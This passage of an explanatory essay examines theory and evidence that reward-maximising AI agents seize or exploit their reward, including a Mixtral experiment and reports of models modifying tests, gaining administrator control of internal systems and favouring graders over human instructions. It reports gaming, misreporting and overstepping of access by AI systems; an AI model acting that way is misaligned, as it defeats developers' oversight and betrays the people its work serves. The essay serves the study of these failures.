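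The proof takes any hypothesis about how people behave and adds the clause "if $E$ happens, start maximising $U$". Until $E$ happens, the altered hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original, so data from before $E$ cannot lower its weight relative to the original. If the clause takes 20 bits, the altered hypotheses keep at least about a millionth as much weight as the originals. The agent can take a one-time penalty of those 20 bits and then maximise $U$ from then on with almost no further penalty. For an agent that just adds up its rewards, $U$ is very simple, and many possible choices of $E$ are simple too.

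More training data helps very little. As the data grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex. But that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and his co-authors compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They then looked for the same effect in a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits),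 which its design prevented it from exceeding.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. Most of the divergence from Mixtral's predictions came at the beginning, because once both speakers had been silent for a while, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent only some of the time.

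GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the teachers. It chose ordinary Mixtral over the agent with a 20-nat budget in 88.7 per cent of cases, and over the agent with a 10-nat budget in 84.7 per cent. A 10-nat budget lets an agent adopt behavior that the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the model trained to imitate them.

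The experiment supports much of the reasoning, but on a small scale. It used one setting and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also point out that it didn't test the claim that reward-maximising behavior tends to be simple. Silence is simple for other reasons, and a flaw in the scoring gave it a high reward. Agents with a fixed budget of 20 nats gave empty replies more often in longer conversations, and those with 10 nats gave them about as often as in shorter ones. So developers can't rely on a fixed budget to restrain an agent more in a longer conversation, even though it leaves less for each token.

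### An agent that expects the worst

Researchers have also used variants of AIXI to design a remedy. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) defined an agent that considers its models of the world from most to least probable, keeping each one until together they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief. For each plan, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any of those models, then chooses the plan for which this figure is highest.

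With ten cycles left in the buttons example, AIXI tries the right button. A 95 per cent pessimistic agent presses left, because Trap has a probability of 1/7 and the agent has to take it into account. The agent would press left even without Trap, because trying the right button in Dud wastes a cycle.

An agent like this would never discover Jackpot alone, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who could be a person. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose an action, and is more likely to do so when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case. If the mentor presses right and gets a reward of 1, only Jackpot fits that result, and the agent can press right from then on.

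Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least about as high as the mentor's, while its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also proved a safety guarantee for any fixed class of events of limited complexity. For any event in the class that has never happened, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with as high a probability as they like, it never causes the event unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't need to know how to describe the event, which is useful because nobody can list every possible disaster.

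The guarantee is for an agent that nobody can run. It also doesn't distinguish new disasters from new successes, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the disasters will probably miss some of the successes.

The 2024 paper applies the same idea to imitation. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its credible hypotheses gives it. Suppose it has two credible hypotheses, one giving three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other giving them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. An agent that stays close to this imitator can't take the third action, and if the credible hypotheses include the truth about the human, the agent must be at least as close to the human as it is to the imitator.

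It is hard to make sure that the set of credible hypotheses includes the true one. In the theorem, a hypothesis counts as credible if its weight is above a cut-off. For 99 per cent confidence that the true hypothesis is included, the cut-off has to be below a hundredth of that hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight is $2^{-1000}$, the cut-off is about $10^{-303}$, and the imitator may have to treat a huge number of strange hypotheses as credible. It could need help almost constantly at first. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set with several neural networks, but are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

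### What trained models have done

The evidence on real models has grown quickly since 2025. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. METR caught some of them modifying the tests or the scoring code itself. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

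*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one experiment in which instructions did little to stop a model from cheating. The model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95 per cent.

By 2026, when developers blocked one way to cheat, agents often found another. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Before that, they had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the attack for METR and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Their behavior looks a lot like that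 of the agent in Cohen's example, which investigates the source of its reward before deciding how to act.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, bears more directly on the 2022 argument. As Rogero describes it, the researchers trained the model o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as its original training progressed. The conflict is roughly the choice between the box and the camera. The experiment covers only one model, but the trend is in the direction the theory predicts.

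### Did anyone need the theorems?

Most of these cases follow from a simpler idea. Developers reward a measure that stands in for what they want, such as passing tests instead of writing good code. When the measure differs from the goal, training favors whatever raises the measure. Long before these models existed, a program rewarded for points in a boat race drove in circles collecting them instead of finishing. The same problem can occur without rewards. Researchers trained a system to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays, and it learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia.

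Theorists have also formalised the simpler idea without AIXI. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in plausible settings with limited resources, maximising a measure that omits some of what people value can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Cohen's argument goes further because it applies even to a perfect measure. He dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for this behavior, because it suggests that designers could fix the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. On his account, they can't, because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process that the agent could control. Models that rewrite scoring code fit his argument better than the boat does. But every real test has flaws, so these cases don't show what a model would do if the measure were perfect.

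In other ways, real models have not behaved like Cohen's ideal agent. An agent that wants the most reward over a long future should avoid getting caught until nobody can stop it. When asked on the podcast Hear This Idea whether weaker agents might cause similar problems on a smaller scale, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to them, since people would shut them off. Yet models have cheated openly and repeatedly on tests that people were watching. We would expect this if training had reinforced particular shortcuts, whether or not the models planned far ahead.

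The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed. In two of the studies that Rogero reviews, they generally did, although one found an exception for GPT models and the other for Claude models. A third found that more capable models cheated less. Rogero is more confident that their cheating has become more sophisticated.

The 2024 result is the best example of the theory adding something to the idea of a bad measure. That idea explains why the teacher's reward was worth exploiting, but not why an agent could exploit it while staying close to an imitator of people, or why most of the divergence from the imitator would come at the start. Cohen and his co-authors derived both from Solomonoff induction and then found something similar in a language model. But Gao and colleagues had already shown in experiments that training too hard on a flawed reward makes results worse even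 at a moderate KL divergence, so the theory helped explain a known problem.

### The objection that reward is a signal

A commenter on the 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs objected that the group's belief about trained agents becoming more like AIXI conflates two claims. Theorists can plausibly define a series of ever more capable agents that converges to something like AIXI. That doesn't mean the systems companies build will converge to it, and the commenter saw little reason to think they would.

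The commenter's reason was that engineers use reward as a signal to get the behavior they want. The difference between maximising reward and behaving as engineers want hardly matters for a weak game-playing program, because they want it to learn to maximise the score. It matters a great deal for more capable systems. The agents in the 2022 argument end up seizing their reward whatever rewards people choose, so people can't use reward to guide them. The commenter found this unsurprising, since these agents solve a mathematical problem in which reward was never required to convey anything.

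On this view, advanced AI has to solve something closer to an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The 2022 paper discusses such games too, but the commenter objected that it pairs a learner of unlimited ability with a person who can send only very crude signals. The commenter also objected that it relies on a rough analogy with AIXI to decide which hypotheses the learner would favor, though AIXI doesn't solve assistance games. People know that everything they see reaches them through their eyes, and they still learn what others want.

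The commenter argued that current training methods already reflect the need for a useful signal. Companies first train a model on human text, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. They then use a fairly secure channel to reward it in episodes, which are separate tasks that are relatively easy to judge. They might move to longer tasks and continual learning, but only if reward still produced the behavior they wanted. To change the commenter's mind, somebody would have to describe a realistic series of agents that get steadily better at assistance games until one suddenly ignores the signal, as AIXI would.

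By September 2026, nobody from AIXI Labs had answered this objection directly. In replies to other commenters, the group's members said that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI and that they want a theory of what those models do. They also said they wouldn't recommend using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would probably advise against it. These replies don't explain why ordinary training should produce an agent that pursues reward the way AIXI does.

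An Anthropic finding on real models supports the commenter. Models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, but telling them during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. For AIXI, permission is just another observation that matters only if it helps predict reward. The trained models seem to have learned different things depending on what the reward meant in context, as you'd expect if reward works as a signal.

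Other findings weaken the objection. The channel was not very secure, since agents could gain administrator control of a company's internal system. OpenAI continued training after it discovered this. The o3 result also suggests that training can make a model focus more on the grader and less on the people the grader represents. Training in episodes evidently doesn't prevent this, although it may still remove the reason to seek long-term power.

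The training methods may also change. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a 2025 plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn from signals in the world and rely less on human judgment. Cohen expects continual learning to be so useful that few developers will give it up without a good reason. The commenter could answer that developers will have a good reason if their agents stop doing what the developers want. But developers would have to notice, and Rogero reports that coding agents cheat more often as people become less able to check their work.
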